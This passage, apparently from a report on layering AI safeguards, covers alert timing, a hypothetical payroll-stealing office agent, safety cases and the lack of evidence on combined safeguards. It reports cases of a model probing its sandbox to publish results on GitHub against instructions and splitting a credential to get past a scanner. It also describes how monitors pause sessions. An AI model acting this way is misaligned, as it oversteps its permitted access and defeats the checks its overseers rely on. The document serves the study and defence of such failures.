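The table uses the response times in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

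| Arrangement | Agent stops at | Actions outside its task |
|---|---|---|
| The password doesn't open the payroll system | 1:00 | None, unless the agent finds another way in |
| The monitoring program pauses the agent | 1:05 | 15 |
| The program alerts an engineer on call | 2:05 at the latest | Up to 195 |
| A manager reads the log in the morning | 8:00 | 1,260 |

If the agent needs ten minutes to copy the payroll file, only the first two arrangements work in time. Requiring approval for access to new systems would also work, because the agent would have to wait until morning for it. A bias audit doesn't address this hazard, so the company has at most two of the three mechanisms against it.

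Under OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, those who want to continue must justify doing so. In June, its on-call staff had let a suspicious evaluation continue. An engineer can still sleep through an alert. Guidelines OpenAI proposed in September address this by pausing a model run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They cover only one stage of training, but the same rule would suit an office agent, since a false alarm at 1:05 only delays some record-keeping until morning.

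Access limits can fail too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model split it into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise.

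Each step in a sequence of actions can look harmless, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence, can pause the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI repeated a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards and reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It says the missed actions were minor but gives no miss rate.

In the morning, someone still has to replace the password, find out what the agent read or sent, reverse any changes and finish the customer records. Nobody can retrieve payroll data that has left the company.

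### What a safety case would require

A safety case sets out claims with their evidence and assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under specific constraints. The second kind suits the hiring tool. For example, the employer might claim that if an update lowers women's impact ratio from 0.9 to 0.7, it will suspend the tool within ten weeks. To support that claim, the employer would need something like the following.

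| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and audit | An alarm occurs within two months in 97% of such cases | The calculation above, checked on past data | Records are complete, and 500 men and 500 women apply each month |
| Stop | HR can suspend the tool within one working day | An unannounced drill | Somebody with authority is on duty |
| Human review | Recruiters can process 1,000 applications a month with an impact ratio of at least 0.8 | A trial month without the tool, followed by an audit | Recruiters stay in practice |

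The case also needs to address how the safeguards work in combination. If the monthly check and the annual audit both use the vendor's log, the employer can't count them as independent. It would have to establish where each safeguard gets its data, who can switch it off and who pays for it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes safety cases as having a process that continues throughout a system's life. The employer would therefore need to revisit its safety case when the model is updated, which gives it a reason to test the new version before using it.

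AI companies have only started to adopt safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines have a member of another team look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. These measures reduce the risk that everyone overlooks the same flaw, but these people all work for the same company and face the same commercial pressure.

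### Missing evidence on combined safeguards

Official guidance favors layering safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries published a guide to AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish. Reversibility is especially useful because it limits harm even when every safeguard has missed the problem.

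Far less evidence exists on how much protection the layers provide together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient at each stage, but this is OpenAI's own judgment of its own systems. No published study appears to have measured how often an audit, a kill switch and human review all fail on the same hazard.

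Yang's experiment has no data on human reviewers either. One AI judge often referred harmful actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8 percent if none does. How well such a judge works in practice depends on whether someone reads the referrals and makes the right decision.

An organisation could collect some of this evidence itself by planting harmless test hazards at unannounced times and recording which safeguards catch them. If at least one safeguard catches the hazard in each of 60 drills, the joint miss rate for hazards of that kind is probably below 5 percent. Supporting the 0.1 percent in the textbook calculation would take about 3,000 drills without a joint miss.
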